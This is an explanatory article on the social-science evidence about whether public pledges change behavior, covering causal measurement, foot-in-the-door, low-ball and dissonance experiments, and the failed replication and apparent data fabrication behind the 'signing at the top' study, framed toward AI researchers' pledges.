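# Do public pledges change later behavior? The social-science evidence and what it predicts for AI researchers' pledges

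## What a public pledge is and how its effect is measured

A public pledge is a statement, visible to others, that the signer will act in a specified way. People have signed pledges to give a tenth of their income to charity, to abstain from sex until marriage and to study more hours a week. Scientists have signed pledges about what they will and will not work on, and some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have made similar promises about the risks of their own field. How well does a researcher's public pledge predict what they will do years later?

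Whether public pledges change behavior is partly a question of psychology and partly one of measurement. Almost all the signers of a pledge can keep it even though they would have acted the same way without it.

### Pledges, intentions, contracts and open letters

*Commitment and Consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2014) lists several forms of commitment, including stating an intention, agreeing to a first request and signing a public pledge. Unlike a private intention, a public pledge has an audience. A researcher who privately decides to resign if her employer drops its safety testing can change her mind without anyone knowing, but if she signs a pledge to do so on a public web page, colleagues and journalists can compare it with what she does.

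A contract with penalties goes further and specifies what a person loses by failing. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) reviews commitment devices, which are arrangements people enter to help themselves carry out plans they would otherwise find hard to keep. It places these devices on a spectrum from hard to soft. Its hard example is a savings account in which the saver forfeits interest after missing a monthly installment, and its soft example is a separate account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation". Most public pledges lie toward the soft end. A signer who backs out loses some self-respect and perhaps some reputation. The loss of reputation could be large for a prominent scientist, but nobody sets it in advance or is responsible for enforcing it.

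Researchers' pledges don't always fit the definition of a commitment device. Bryan and colleagues exclude arrangements meant to influence other people strategically, and they point out that whether something is a commitment device depends more on the motive than on the terms. Two researchers can sign the same pledge, one because she fears a high salary will tempt her later and the other because he hopes rivals will sign too. Evidence about savers and dieters who wanted help with self-control probably applies better to the first researcher.

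An open letter that asks others to act differs from a "self-binding pledge", which is a pledge about the signer's own conduct. Somebody who signs a letter urging governments to ban a weapon has promised nothing about their own conduct, so nothing they do later could break a promise made by signing. The signature may still be decent evidence of what they believe. Some documents contain both a demand on governments and a promise by the signers, and only the promise can have a record of being kept.

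A pledge's wording also determines what counts as keeping it. Wright, Arora and Wright (2024), in *I Promise to Work Hard*, had students promise both a number of study hours and a target grade. Students largely controlled their hours, but their grades also depended on ability, earlier schooling and other factors. Similarly, a researcher can keep a promise not to work on a certain kind of system without anyone's help, but keeping a promise that the system will be safe also depends on colleagues, managers and how the system behaves.

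### Follow-through rate and pledge effect

The follow-through rate is the share of signers who do what they pledged, whatever their reason. The pledge effect is the difference between what signers do and what the same people would have done without the pledge. Suppose a hundred researchers promise never to build autonomous weapons, and 98 of them never do. The follow-through rate is 98%. If 97 of the hundred would never have built them even without the pledge, the pledge effect is one percentage point.

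The right measure of a pledge depends on the decision it will inform. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes decisions that need only a prediction from those that depend on cause and effect. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a good forecast, while someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Similarly, a journalist or regulator deciding whether to count on the people who signed a pledge can use the follow-through rate. Anyone deciding whether to write a pledge and collect signatures needs to know whether signing changes behavior, and even a 98% follow-through rate doesn't show that on its own.

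### The gap between signers and non-signers

The obvious way to look for an effect is to compare people who signed with people who did not. The trouble is selection: people who sign already differ from people who do not. Virginity-pledge research is the standard case, since religious teenagers are likelier to sign and also likelier to abstain without signing. In words, the relation is:

raw gap between signers and non-signers = pledge effect on signers + selection

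In symbols, let $S=1$ for a person who signed and $S=0$ for one who did not, and let $Y=1$ if the person acts as the pledge describes and $Y=0$ otherwise. Each person has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$ is what they do if they sign and $Y(0)$ is what they do if they don't. Writing $E[\,\cdot \mid S=1]$ for the average among signers,

$$E[Y \mid S=1]-E[Y \mid S=0]=\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid S=1]}_{\text{pledge effect on signers}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid S=1]-E[Y(0)\mid S=0]}_{\text{selection}}$$

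The equation is true by construction because it comes from subtracting and then adding back $E[Y(0)\mid S=1]$, the share of signers who would have acted had they never signed. Nobody can observe that share directly, because the signers did sign. Researchers who study pledge effects are mostly trying to estimate it.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the left-hand side the "prima facie" causal effect, meaning the effect at first impression. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls it the average predictive effect, and gives a hypothetical example in which smoking marijuana has no effect on lifespan, yet smokers die younger because the people who take up smoking were already likely to have worse health.

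In an invented example, 60% of the people who signed a pledge take the pledged action, compared with 30% of those who did not sign. A researcher finds that among non-signers who looked just like the signers before the pledge existed, 55% take the action. The raw gap is 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points, but the pledge accounts for only 60 − 55 = 5 of them. Selection accounts for the other 55 − 30 = 25, so treating the whole gap as the pledge's effect would overstate that effect sixfold.

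The 55% is an estimate of the share of signers who would have acted without the pledge, which nobody can observe. If signers were a little more motivated than similar non-signers in a way no questionnaire measured, and 58% of them would have acted anyway, the effect shrinks to 2 points.

The 25 points due to selection are still useful to someone who only needs to predict whether a person will act. An observer who knows only that a stranger signed should raise the estimate that the stranger will act from 30% to 60%. If the observer already expected 55% based on the stranger's history and opinions, the signature should raise the estimate by only 5 points. A pledge is therefore most informative about people of whom little else is known, and it may be less informative about a researcher with a long public record.

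Selection can also make the raw gap understate the effect, if enough of the signers sought out a commitment device because they expected to fail without one, as people often do. The effect in the equation is the effect on people who chose to sign, so pressing a whole profession to sign could have a larger or smaller effect per person.

### What experiments, matching and retention records can establish

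A randomized experiment deals with selection by deciding at random who is asked to pledge. In the study by Wright and colleagues, students in an introductory economics course all answered the same opening survey questions, including what grade they expected. The survey then ended for one randomly chosen group, while the other group went on to choose a target grade, promise hours of work and sign a pledge to the instructor. The methods paper *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* explains that randomization makes such groups alike on average in measured and unmeasured traits. The selection term is therefore zero on average, and the raw gap between the groups estimates the effect.

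Experiments have their own limits. The one just described combined a pledge with setting a goal, so it can measure only their combined effect. Some experiments randomize the offer of a pledge and let people refuse, which measures the effect of being asked. If 40% of those asked sign, and asking raises the share who act by 2 percentage points, the effect on the signers is 2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 points, assuming the request didn't change the behavior of those who refused. Experiments also tend to use small promises and short periods, because no one can randomly assign scientists to a vow and follow them for twenty years.

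When people choose for themselves whether to sign, researchers usually fall back on matching, which compares signers with non-signers who were alike before the pledge. Rosenbaum (2009), in *Patient Teenagers?*, describes the ideal as an exact duplicate of every signer among the non-signers. This is seldom possible, and *Post-matching analysis after coarsened exact matching* attributes the problem to the number of traits involved. Twenty yes-or-no traits already make more than a million combinations. Researchers therefore often match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given measured traits would sign. Two people with the same score may differ on any single trait, but the measured traits should balance out across the groups.

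The traits used for matching must be measured before the signing. Matching on attitudes recorded a year later might remove part of the pledge's effect from the estimate. Matching also balances only the traits that were measured. Researchers can use a survey to record AI researchers' age, employer and stated level of concern, but would find it harder to measure how they behave when a promotion is at stake.

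Retention data come from following signers over the years and recording who still acts on the pledge. A retention curve plots the share still acting on it against years since signing. The standard example is the donation records of Giving What We Can, an organization whose members pledge to give 10% of their income to charity. Such records can cover a decade or more of real and costly behavior, which hardly any experiment does. But they have no comparison group, so by themselves they give a follow-through rate and not a pledge effect. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) uses surveys of pledgers to estimate how much of their giving would have happened without the organization. This is better than ignoring the problem, but pledgers have to guess what they would have given.

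### Self-reports, silence and short follow-up

Some studies identify signers by asking people afterward whether they signed, which can badly distort a comparison. Rosenbaum (2006), in *Reborn a virgin*, found that teenagers who had broken a pledge were especially likely to deny in a later survey that they had ever made one. Suppose 60 of 100 signers act, and 30 of 100 non-signers do. If half of the 40 signers who failed to act deny having signed, a survey will count 80 signers, of whom 60 (75%) acted, and 120 non-signers, of whom 30 (25%) acted. The measured gap is then 50 percentage points, although the true gap is 30.

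People's reports of the behavior itself can also be inaccurate, because signers have more reason than others to hide a lapse. This bias usually makes a pledge look more effective than it is, so a self-report study that finds no effect can be more persuasive than one that finds a modest benefit.

Giving What We Can encourages its members to report donations but does not require it, as Whitfield notes, so a missing record does not prove a broken pledge. If 100 people sign a pledge and 40 report that they acted, 10 report that they did not, and 50 never answer, the follow-through rate among those who replied is 80%. The true rate among all 100 could be anything from 40% to 90%. Narrowing that range requires an outside source, such as tax records or a determined attempt to reach the people who did not answer.

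A short follow-up can overstate how well people keep a pledge. If a tenth of the remaining signers dropped out every year, 90% would remain after one year but only about 35% after ten. Real drop-out need not be steady, which is a reason to look at the whole retention curve. The late part of the curve also depends on the earliest signers, who may have been keener than the people who joined once the pledge was well known. Compliance rates can also mislead when a pledge applies only in certain circumstances. If a researcher pledges to stop work when a system passes some danger threshold, every year before then counts as perfect compliance, even though the pledge has not yet been tested.

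### Percentage points and effect size

Studies report effects in two main units. When the outcome is a share of people, the natural unit is the percentage point. A rise from 55% to 60% is 5 percentage points, though a press release may describe it as a relative increase of about 9%. When the outcome is an average, such as hours worked or money given, researchers often use effect size, written $d$, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). If signers average 6 hours a week on safety work, similar non-signers average 5, and the standard deviation is 5 hours, then $d = (6-5)/5 = 0.2$. By the convention that Rosenbaum follows, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

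Percentage points convert roughly to $d$. When about half of people take an action, the yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 5-point effect in the invented example is a $d$ of about 0.1, half of what counts as small. That still means five more people in every hundred take the action, which could matter a great deal if the action is important enough.

An effect of that size is also easy to miss. With 100 signers and 100 matched non-signers, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a measured effect of 5 points would be compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 19. Detecting a 5-point effect reliably would take around 1,500 people in each group. A small study that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a real benefit or harm.

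## Experiments on consistency between a first commitment and later action

The usual argument that pledges change behavior comes from social psychology. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who studied how salespeople and fundraisers get people to say yes, argued in *Influence* (1984) that people who have taken a stand or a first step feel pressure to act consistently with it. Textbooks repeat the claim. According to Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Requests*, people who make a small gesture of support, such as signing a petition, are later more willing to make a much larger contribution. If that holds generally, signing a pledge should itself make people more likely to keep it.

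Most of the evidence comes from randomized experiments, so selection is much less of a problem here. The harder questions are how large the effects are and whether results from studies of soap surveys and lawn signs apply to a promise that lasts for years.

### Why a first step might matter

The most famous explanation is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger described in 1957. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues) defines it as the discomfort people feel when they hold two contradictory thoughts, including thoughts about their own behavior. People try to remove the discomfort, often by changing one of the thoughts. Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) gave participants a boring task, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On Festinger's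 account, people paid $1 lacked the good reason to lie that $20 gave the others, so they removed the contradiction by deciding that the task hadn't been so dull.

A signer who is about to break a pledge should feel the same kind of discomfort. She could remove it by keeping the pledge, or by deciding that the pledge never covered this case or that the danger is smaller than she used to think. Dissonance theory doesn't predict which she will do. For a researcher who has been offered a large salary, changing her mind about the danger may be the easiest of these.

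Daryl Bem's self-perception theory (1967) explains this consistency without relying on discomfort. Bem proposed that people often infer their attitudes as an outside observer would, by looking at what they have done. A woman who signs a petition about road safety may conclude that she cares about road safety, and act that way when the next request comes. Bem expected this to happen mostly when a person's feelings are weak or unclear. It therefore seems more likely to affect a student who has never thought about an issue than a researcher who has argued about AI risk for ten years.

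People may also want to look consistent to others, even if signing didn't change what they believe. If this is the main reason people keep promises, a pledge should work for as long as the people whose opinion matters to the signer remember it and can see what she does.

### Foot-in-the-door requests

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser ran the best-known experiments on how a first commitment affects later action. Their 1966 paper *Compliance Without Pressure* named the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which a person makes a small request and then a larger one.

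In their first experiment, Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could come into the house for two hours and go through the cupboards to list household products. Of the women who heard only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered eight questions about household soap three days earlier.

Another group in the same experiment is more relevant to pledges. These women agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller said he was only lining up people for the survey and didn't ask the questions. Later, 12 of the 36 women in this group (33%) agreed to the home visit, compared with 8 of the 36 who heard only the large request, a difference that could easily be chance. Agreeing to answer the questions had much less effect than answering them, if it had any.

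In the second experiment, experimenters went door to door asking residents either to put up a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked each resident to allow a large, ugly billboard reading "Drive Carefully" on the front lawn. Of the residents who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted the small safe-driving sign and between 47% and 48% in the three groups that had received other first requests.

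One of those groups had only signed a petition about keeping California beautiful. They had promised nothing about traffic safety, so a wish to keep a promise can't explain why they were almost three times as likely to accept the billboard. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request may come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things, which is close to Bem's idea. This effect is fairly diffuse and gives little reason to think that the exact content of a pledge would bind anybody.

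Both experiments counted people who said yes. The men never came to search the cupboards and no billboard went up.

Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To Comply or Not Comply*, tested the self-perception explanation more directly. They telephoned some people with a small request that almost everyone would accept (answering eight survey questions) and others with a large one that almost everyone would refuse (answering fifty). Later, a caller for a different organization asked both groups to answer thirty questions. Compared with people who had received no earlier call, those who had accepted the small request agreed more often, and those who had refused the large one agreed less often. People seem to learn something about themselves from refusing as well as from accepting. The second organization had no way of knowing about the first call, so a wish to look consistent to the caller is not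 a good explanation.

Later studies found much smaller effects than Freedman and Fraser did. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the experiments and found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small first request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. When about half of people agree overall, that is a difference of roughly 17 percentage points, compared with 31 and 59 in the original experiments. Dillard and colleagues also found that the technique works only when the topic is prosocial, as it is for most pledges, and that how well it works depends on whether the first request comes with an incentive.

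In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated Freedman and Fraser's original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and people became less willing to comply over the decade. They also note that no later study has matched the original effect size. Because the result differed between neighboring countries, it is a weak basis for predicting what an international group of scientists will do.

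The technique can also backfire. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied whether the second request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person made it. Three of the four combinations raised compliance. When the same person asked again immediately, people agreed less often than those who heard only the large request, presumably because they felt taken advantage of. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the research and concluded that a small first request can set off at least six processes, including self-perception, commitment, conformity and reactance, which is the urge to resist pressure. The result of any one study depends on how these processes combine. This explanation fits the scattered results well, but it makes it hard to predict whether a particular first step will help.

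### Low-balling

In low-balling, the requester gets a person to agree to an attractive offer and then reveals that the terms are worse. *The Low-Ball Compliance Procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) gives the example of a car salesperson who agrees on a price with a customer and then claims to discover that the car costs $500 more. Low-balling is closer to a pledge than the foot-in-the-door technique is, because the person faces worse terms for the action she already agreed to rather than a new and larger request. A signer is in a similar position when she finds that keeping her word will mean losing a promotion.

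Cialdini and colleagues introduced the procedure in 1978 with three experiments. In the first, they asked students to take part in a study that began at 7 a.m. Of the 29 students who heard the starting time before they answered, 7 (24%) turned up, compared with 18 (53%) of the 34 who heard it only after they had agreed. Turning up is better evidence than a spoken yes because it required the students to get up early. In the second experiment, dormitory residents agreed to display charity posters and then learned that they would have to fetch the posters themselves. Six out of ten did so, compared with two out of ten of those who knew from the start. In the third experiment, which had 48 people in each group, the rates were 60% and 31%.

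Burger and Caputo combined 19 comparisons from published studies, with 1,749 participants in all. In the low-ball groups 53.7% complied, compared with 32.6% in the control groups, so the odds of complying were about 2.4 times as high. They added up the participants across studies, which can mislead if an unusual study has groups of very different sizes. In one such study, a 1987 experiment, 75% of the 64 people in the low-ball conditions complied, compared with 4% of the 24 controls. Leaving it out reduces the overall gap from 21 percentage points to 19, so the result doesn't depend on it.

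A bigger concern is that Burger and Caputo included only articles in academic journals, where experiments that find nothing are less likely to appear. In a related technique, called "but you are free", the requester reminds people that they can refuse. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* pools 52 experiments and reports an average effect size of 0.44, which is close to medium. Only seven of the experiments had a low risk of bias, and for those the estimate was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. Burger and Caputo did not grade their studies for risk of bias, so the true low-ball effect could well be smaller than 21 points.

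The most useful finding for pledges is that fewer people followed through when the cost rose by more. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked people to give to a cancer charity and, once they agreed, asked them to increase the amount to $2. When the first request was for $1.50, 40.5% gave the $2, compared with 18.9% when it was for $1 and 10.8% when it was for 50 cents. Of the people asked for $2 from the start, 26.3% gave.

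Burger and Caputo then looked at the five comparisons in which the final cost was at least 50% higher than the first. Low-balling did not increase compliance in these comparisons. Compliance was 27.6%, against 35.5% in the control groups, a difference that could be due to chance. The studies included only 312 people and involved trivial sums of money, so they at most suggest that a first commitment keeps people complying after a small increase in cost but not a large one. The increase would be far more than 50% for a researcher who signed a pledge as a graduate student and ten years later had to give up a fortune in company stock to keep it.

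It's still not clear why low-balling works. Cialdini and colleagues thought that people become committed to the action. But Jerry Burger and Richard Petty (1981) found that the effect shrank or vanished when a different person made the more demanding request, which suggests that people felt obliged to the first requester. In another pair of studies, people complied less often with the more demanding request if the requester had interrupted them before they could say yes aloud. People who say yes aloud may comply because they don't want to look insincere, though Burger and Caputo point out that speaking aloud could also strengthen the other kinds of commitment. If the obligation is mostly to a particular person, people should be more likely to keep a pledge made to a colleague than one typed into a web form.

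### The 2024 replication of the dissonance experiment

Most research on dissonance has used the "induced-compliance" experiment, in which participants write an essay arguing for a position they oppose. The researcher reminds some of them that they are free to refuse (high choice) and tells the rest to start (low choice). According to the theory, people who chose freely should move their opinion further toward the essay than people who feel they had no choice, because they can't blame the researcher for what they wrote.

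*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test of this idea than any before it. The replication was based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had ten people in each group and found an effect size of 2.40, compared with averages of 0.51 or 0.81 in meta-analyses of similar experiments. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the team fixed its hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

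Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the topic, which students predictably dislike. Two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for the rise, one with high choice and one with low choice. A third group, also with high choice, wrote about other policies the university should look into. The high-choice procedure resembled a small pledge. The experimenter asked whether the student was willing, waited for a spoken yes, and had the student sign and date a form acknowledging that the arguments were for a university committee.

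Students in the high-choice essay group did feel freer to decline, rating their freedom at 6.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.4 in the low-choice group. But their opinions were no closer to what they wrote than the low-choice group's were, even though they had agreed aloud and signed a form. Support for the fee rise, also on a scale from 1 to 9, averaged 2.60 after the high-choice essay and 2.66 after the low-choice essay. The effect size was −0.03, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.04, which rules out even a small effect.

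Writing arguments for the fee rise made students more favorable to it than students who wrote about other policies, who averaged 2.14. The effect size was 0.26. Since an earlier survey, students who argued for the rise had moved by about one point and the others by half a point, so about half the shift would apparently have happened without the arguments.

Dissonance could explain the other half, since Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency and later researchers added the emphasis on choice. The students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the third group. But in the high-choice essay group, the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up the least favorable to the fee rise, the reverse of what one would expect if discomfort were driving the change. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because they had not designed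 the study to examine feelings. A simpler possibility is that students who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for something find some of them convincing. That would be a reason to have pledge signers write out why they are signing, but the signature itself would have no particular role.

Defenders of the theory responded quickly. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones (2024) pointed out that students in the low-choice group rated their freedom of choice near the middle of the scale, so many of them may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalyzed the data by how free the students said they felt rather than by assigned group. Among students who argued for the unpopular policy, only those who reported high freedom of choice had shifted their opinions to match.

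This finding could reflect selection, because the experimenters randomly assigned whether students had a choice, not how free they felt. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that students with strong opinions may have felt less free while writing the essay and also been harder to persuade, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance. They also found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, yet the original researchers had interpreted the results as support for the theory. The comparison between randomly assigned groups seems to be stronger evidence than the comparison based on how free students felt.

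Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggested that the short unrelated task at the start, the length of the essays or the pandemic might have hidden the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that if a brief filler task can eliminate dissonance, dissonance would disappear in most natural situations, because people are almost always busy with something. This seems right, and it applies even more strongly to pledges, since an effect that disappears after a few minutes of distraction won't make a scientist keep a pledge for a decade.

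Sleegers and colleagues don't think they have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one kind of experiment. Their survey of the older literature is perhaps more damaging than the replication. They found about a hundred induced-compliance experiments going back to the 1960s, with a median of 13.5 people per group. Detecting a typical effect in social psychology takes about 86 people per group. None of the older experiments had groups that large, and none had registered its analysis in advance.

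Buttlar and colleagues suggest other methods, such as "induced hypocrisy", in which people speak up for a practice they believe in and then recall times they failed to follow it. This resembles a pledge more closely than writing an essay in favor of higher fees does, because most signers agree with what they sign. It also suggests that reminding signers of their lapses might change their behavior more than signing did.

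### The gap between intention and behavior

A pledge might also work simply by making someone more determined to act. Comparing people with strong and weak intentions is a poor way to measure how much a stronger intention changes behavior, because selection is again a problem. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) instead reviewed 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions, and looked at what those people did afterward.

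On average, the treatments raised intentions by an effect size of 0.66 and changed behavior by 0.36, a little over half as much. The effect on behavior is still substantial, equal to about 18 percentage points for an action that about half of people take.

A pledge will probably change behavior less than these treatments did, for two reasons. First, some of the treatments may have changed behavior directly, for instance by teaching people a skill, in which case the rise in intentions explains only part of the effect. Second, Webb and Sheeran chose experiments in which intentions had clearly risen, whereas many people who sign a pledge are already determined to do what it says, so signing can't strengthen their intentions much. If a pledge raised its signers' intentions by 0.2, the same ratio would give a change in behavior of about 0.11, or between 5 and 6 percentage points.

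There is a similar gap between agreeing and acting with the "door-in-the-face" technique, in which the requester makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then a smaller one. The meta-analysis *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and agreeing to the request, from 89 comparisons, but only 0.08 for doing what was asked, from 53 comparisons. The two figures come from partly different studies, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, experiments that measure only verbal agreement probably make a technique look more effective than it is.

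### From weeks to years

Vaidis and colleagues measured opinions as soon as the students had finished writing. Chartrand and colleagues waited two days at most, and Freedman and Fraser about two weeks. Dillard and colleagues found that the delay between the two requests made no difference to the foot-in-the-door effect, but the delays in such experiments last only days or weeks.

Experiments this short can't show whether an effect lasts or fades. Suppose a first commitment raises the share of people who act by 17 points, and the effect then halves every six months. After two weeks it would be about 16 points, and hardly any experiment is large enough to detect a one-point drop. After three years it would be about a quarter of a point.

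The stakes also differ. Showing up at 7 a.m. was probably the most demanding thing anyone did in these experiments. Keeping a pledge to leave an employer, or to turn down a well-paid kind of work, is far harder, and there are hints in the low-ball studies that commitment has less effect as the action becomes harder.

Social pressure also works in a different direction in these experiments than it does for AI researchers. In a foot-in-the-door or low-ball experiment, a polite stranger is waiting for an answer, in person or by phone, and the easiest response is to say yes again. Consistency and politeness both favor that answer, and the experiments mostly can't separate their effects. A researcher deciding whether to keep a pledge will more often face a manager or a team that would like her to break it.

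## The retracted study of signing at the top of a form

The timing of a signature might also matter. People usually sign a tax return or an insurance form at the bottom, after they have entered any false figures. They are signing a veracity statement, which declares that the information on the form is true. If they signed it at the top, they would presumably have honesty in mind when they reached the first line where they could gain by lying.

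The idea behind signing at the top of a form is more modest than the claim that people keep pledges in order to be consistent, since the signature only has to affect them for the few minutes it takes to fill in the form. The idea became popular after a 2012 paper reported large effects. Larger experiments later found no effect, and other researchers found strong signs of tampering in the data behind two of the paper's three studies.

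### The three original studies

Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

In the first study, 101 people at the University of North Carolina had five minutes to solve 20 math puzzles and earned $1 for each one they said they had solved. They counted their own correct answers and threw the worksheet away, so they had no reason to think anyone could check. But each worksheet carried a unique identifier that let the experimenters compare real and claimed scores. Participants then filled in a mock tax form, reporting their earnings and the cost of their trip to the laboratory. A third signed a statement at the top of the form that their report was truthful, a third signed it at the bottom, and a third signed nothing.

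The forms differed only in where people signed. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. That 42-point gap is twice the average low-ball effect. The average overstatement was 3.94 puzzles for people who signed at the bottom and 0.77 for those who signed at the top, and the average travel claims were $9.62 and $5.27.

The second study, with 60 people, compared only signing at the top of the form with signing at the bottom, and found a smaller effect in the same direction. Shu and colleagues also reported that signing first worked by bringing ethics to mind, but only one of these two small experiments supported that explanation.

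The third study seemed to show that signing at the top made people more honest outside the laboratory. An insurance company in the southeastern United States asked customers to report the current odometer readings of up to four cars. The data covered 13,488 policies. Some customers signed the sentence "I promise that the information I am providing is true" at the top of the form, and others at the bottom. The researchers subtracted each car's previous reading from the new one to get the miles driven. Customers who signed at the top reported about 2,400 more miles, a difference of 10.3%. People who drive less generally pay less for insurance, so Shu and colleagues took the higher figure as a sign of honesty.

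Governments in several countries tried moving or adding signature prompts on forms, which looked like a cheap way to collect more tax. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. A local authority in the United Kingdom found no significant difference between signing at the top of the form and signing at the bottom. In Guatemala, an extra signature prompt before an online tax form had no effect. In the United States, vendors declared higher sales to the government when their form began with a signature prompt, but the comparison group had no prompt at all, so the result doesn't show where a signature should go. One local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time trying to move the signature box.

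### Six experiments that found no effect

Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and Bazerman were testing whether signing first would reduce cheating online. When their experiments repeatedly found no effect, they asked Bazerman's four co-authors on the 2012 paper to join them in repeating its first study. All five original authors therefore co-wrote the paper that reported the failure to replicate.

The six new experiments had 5,794 participants in total. In the first, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and received one raffle ticket for each point they reported. Honest reports would have averaged 13. People who signed first reported 14.76 on average and the others reported 14.48, so both groups cheated a little, to about the same degree. The next four experiments paid people for unscrambling words. Some of the words had no solution, so anyone who claimed more than the possible maximum had lied.

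The sixth experiment, the direct replication, used the same math puzzles and tax form with 1,235 people at laboratories in Boston and Chicago. Kristal and colleagues registered the analysis in advance and recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.10. The original study had reported an effect size of 1.05 for the number of puzzles people claimed to have solved.

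In the table below, a negative effect size means that people cheated less when they signed first.

| Experiment | People | Task | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, study 1 | 101 | Math puzzles, tax form | −1.05 |
| 2012, study 2 | 60 | Math puzzles, tax form | −0.53 |
| 2012, study 3 | 13,488 | Odometer readings | −0.20 |
| 2020, study 1 | 444 | Die rolls | 0.11 |
| 2020, study 2 | 408 | Scrambled words | −0.01 |
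| 2020, study 3 | 442 | Scrambled words | 0.05 |
| 2020, study 4 | 743 | Scrambled words | −0.05 |
| 2020, study 5 | 2,522 | Scrambled words | 0.01 |
| 2020, study 6 (direct replication) | 1,235 | Math puzzles, tax form | 0.04 |

(The 2020 paper prints the last figure with a minus sign, but gives a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.15, which is centered on +0.04. The other statistics also suggest that people who signed first cheated very slightly more. It makes no practical difference.)

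The sixth experiment found no effect either, even though it used the tax form. The first five didn't use official-looking forms and carried no risk of punishment, so a signature may have meant less to people in those. Kristal and colleagues also looked for conditions under which signing first might work, comparing typing with handwriting, students with online workers, small payments with larger ones, and tasks on which few people cheated with tasks on which more than half did. None of these made a difference. They concluded that the laboratory results of 2012 were probably false positives from small samples, and advised governments to stop using the technique.

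Kristal and colleagues also found that the two groups in the insurance data differed before the experiment began. The cars of customers who would later sign at the bottom had an average odometer reading of 75,035 miles, compared with 59,693 for those who would sign at the top. With this many customers, random assignment would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1,700 miles, but this gap was more than 15,000, about six times the effect that the study reported. They suggested that the randomization had failed or had perhaps never happened, and they posted the data publicly online.

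### The evidence of fabrication in the insurance data

A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and noticed a problem much worse than bad randomization. They took what they had found to Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, behavioral scientists who write Data Colada, a blog about research methods. The blog published the two groups' joint analysis in August 2021.

The first clue was the distribution of miles driven. Most people drive a moderate amount and a few drive very little or a great deal, so a graph of real mileage has a hump in the middle. The graph of the insurance data was flat, with about as many customers driving 500 miles as 10,000 or 40,000. A random number generator that spread 13,488 cars evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles would put about 135 of them in each band of 500 miles. The file has 115 cars in the lowest band, 136 between 5,000 and 5,500, 134 between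 10,000 and 10,500, and 126 in the highest band.

The graph also stopped abruptly at 50,000 miles. Although 1,339 customers had driven between 45,000 and 50,000 miles, none had driven further. The time between the two readings varied from customer to customer and nobody knows the exact times, so it is hard to say what the right distribution would be. But no plausible mixture of drivers and periods would give a flat distribution that ends so sharply, and all four cars showed the same pattern. The average is also consistent with a random number generator, since numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 50,000 average 25,000 and the two groups in the experiment together averaged about 24,900.

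The second clue was the lack of rounding in the new odometer readings. When people write down a large number by hand, many of them round it, putting 17,500 rather than 17,498, and the earlier readings contained plenty of round numbers. In the new readings, which customers had supposedly written on a paper form, numbers ending in 00 or 000 were no more common than any others. That pattern is very unlikely in numbers written by hand, but it is what a random number generator would produce.

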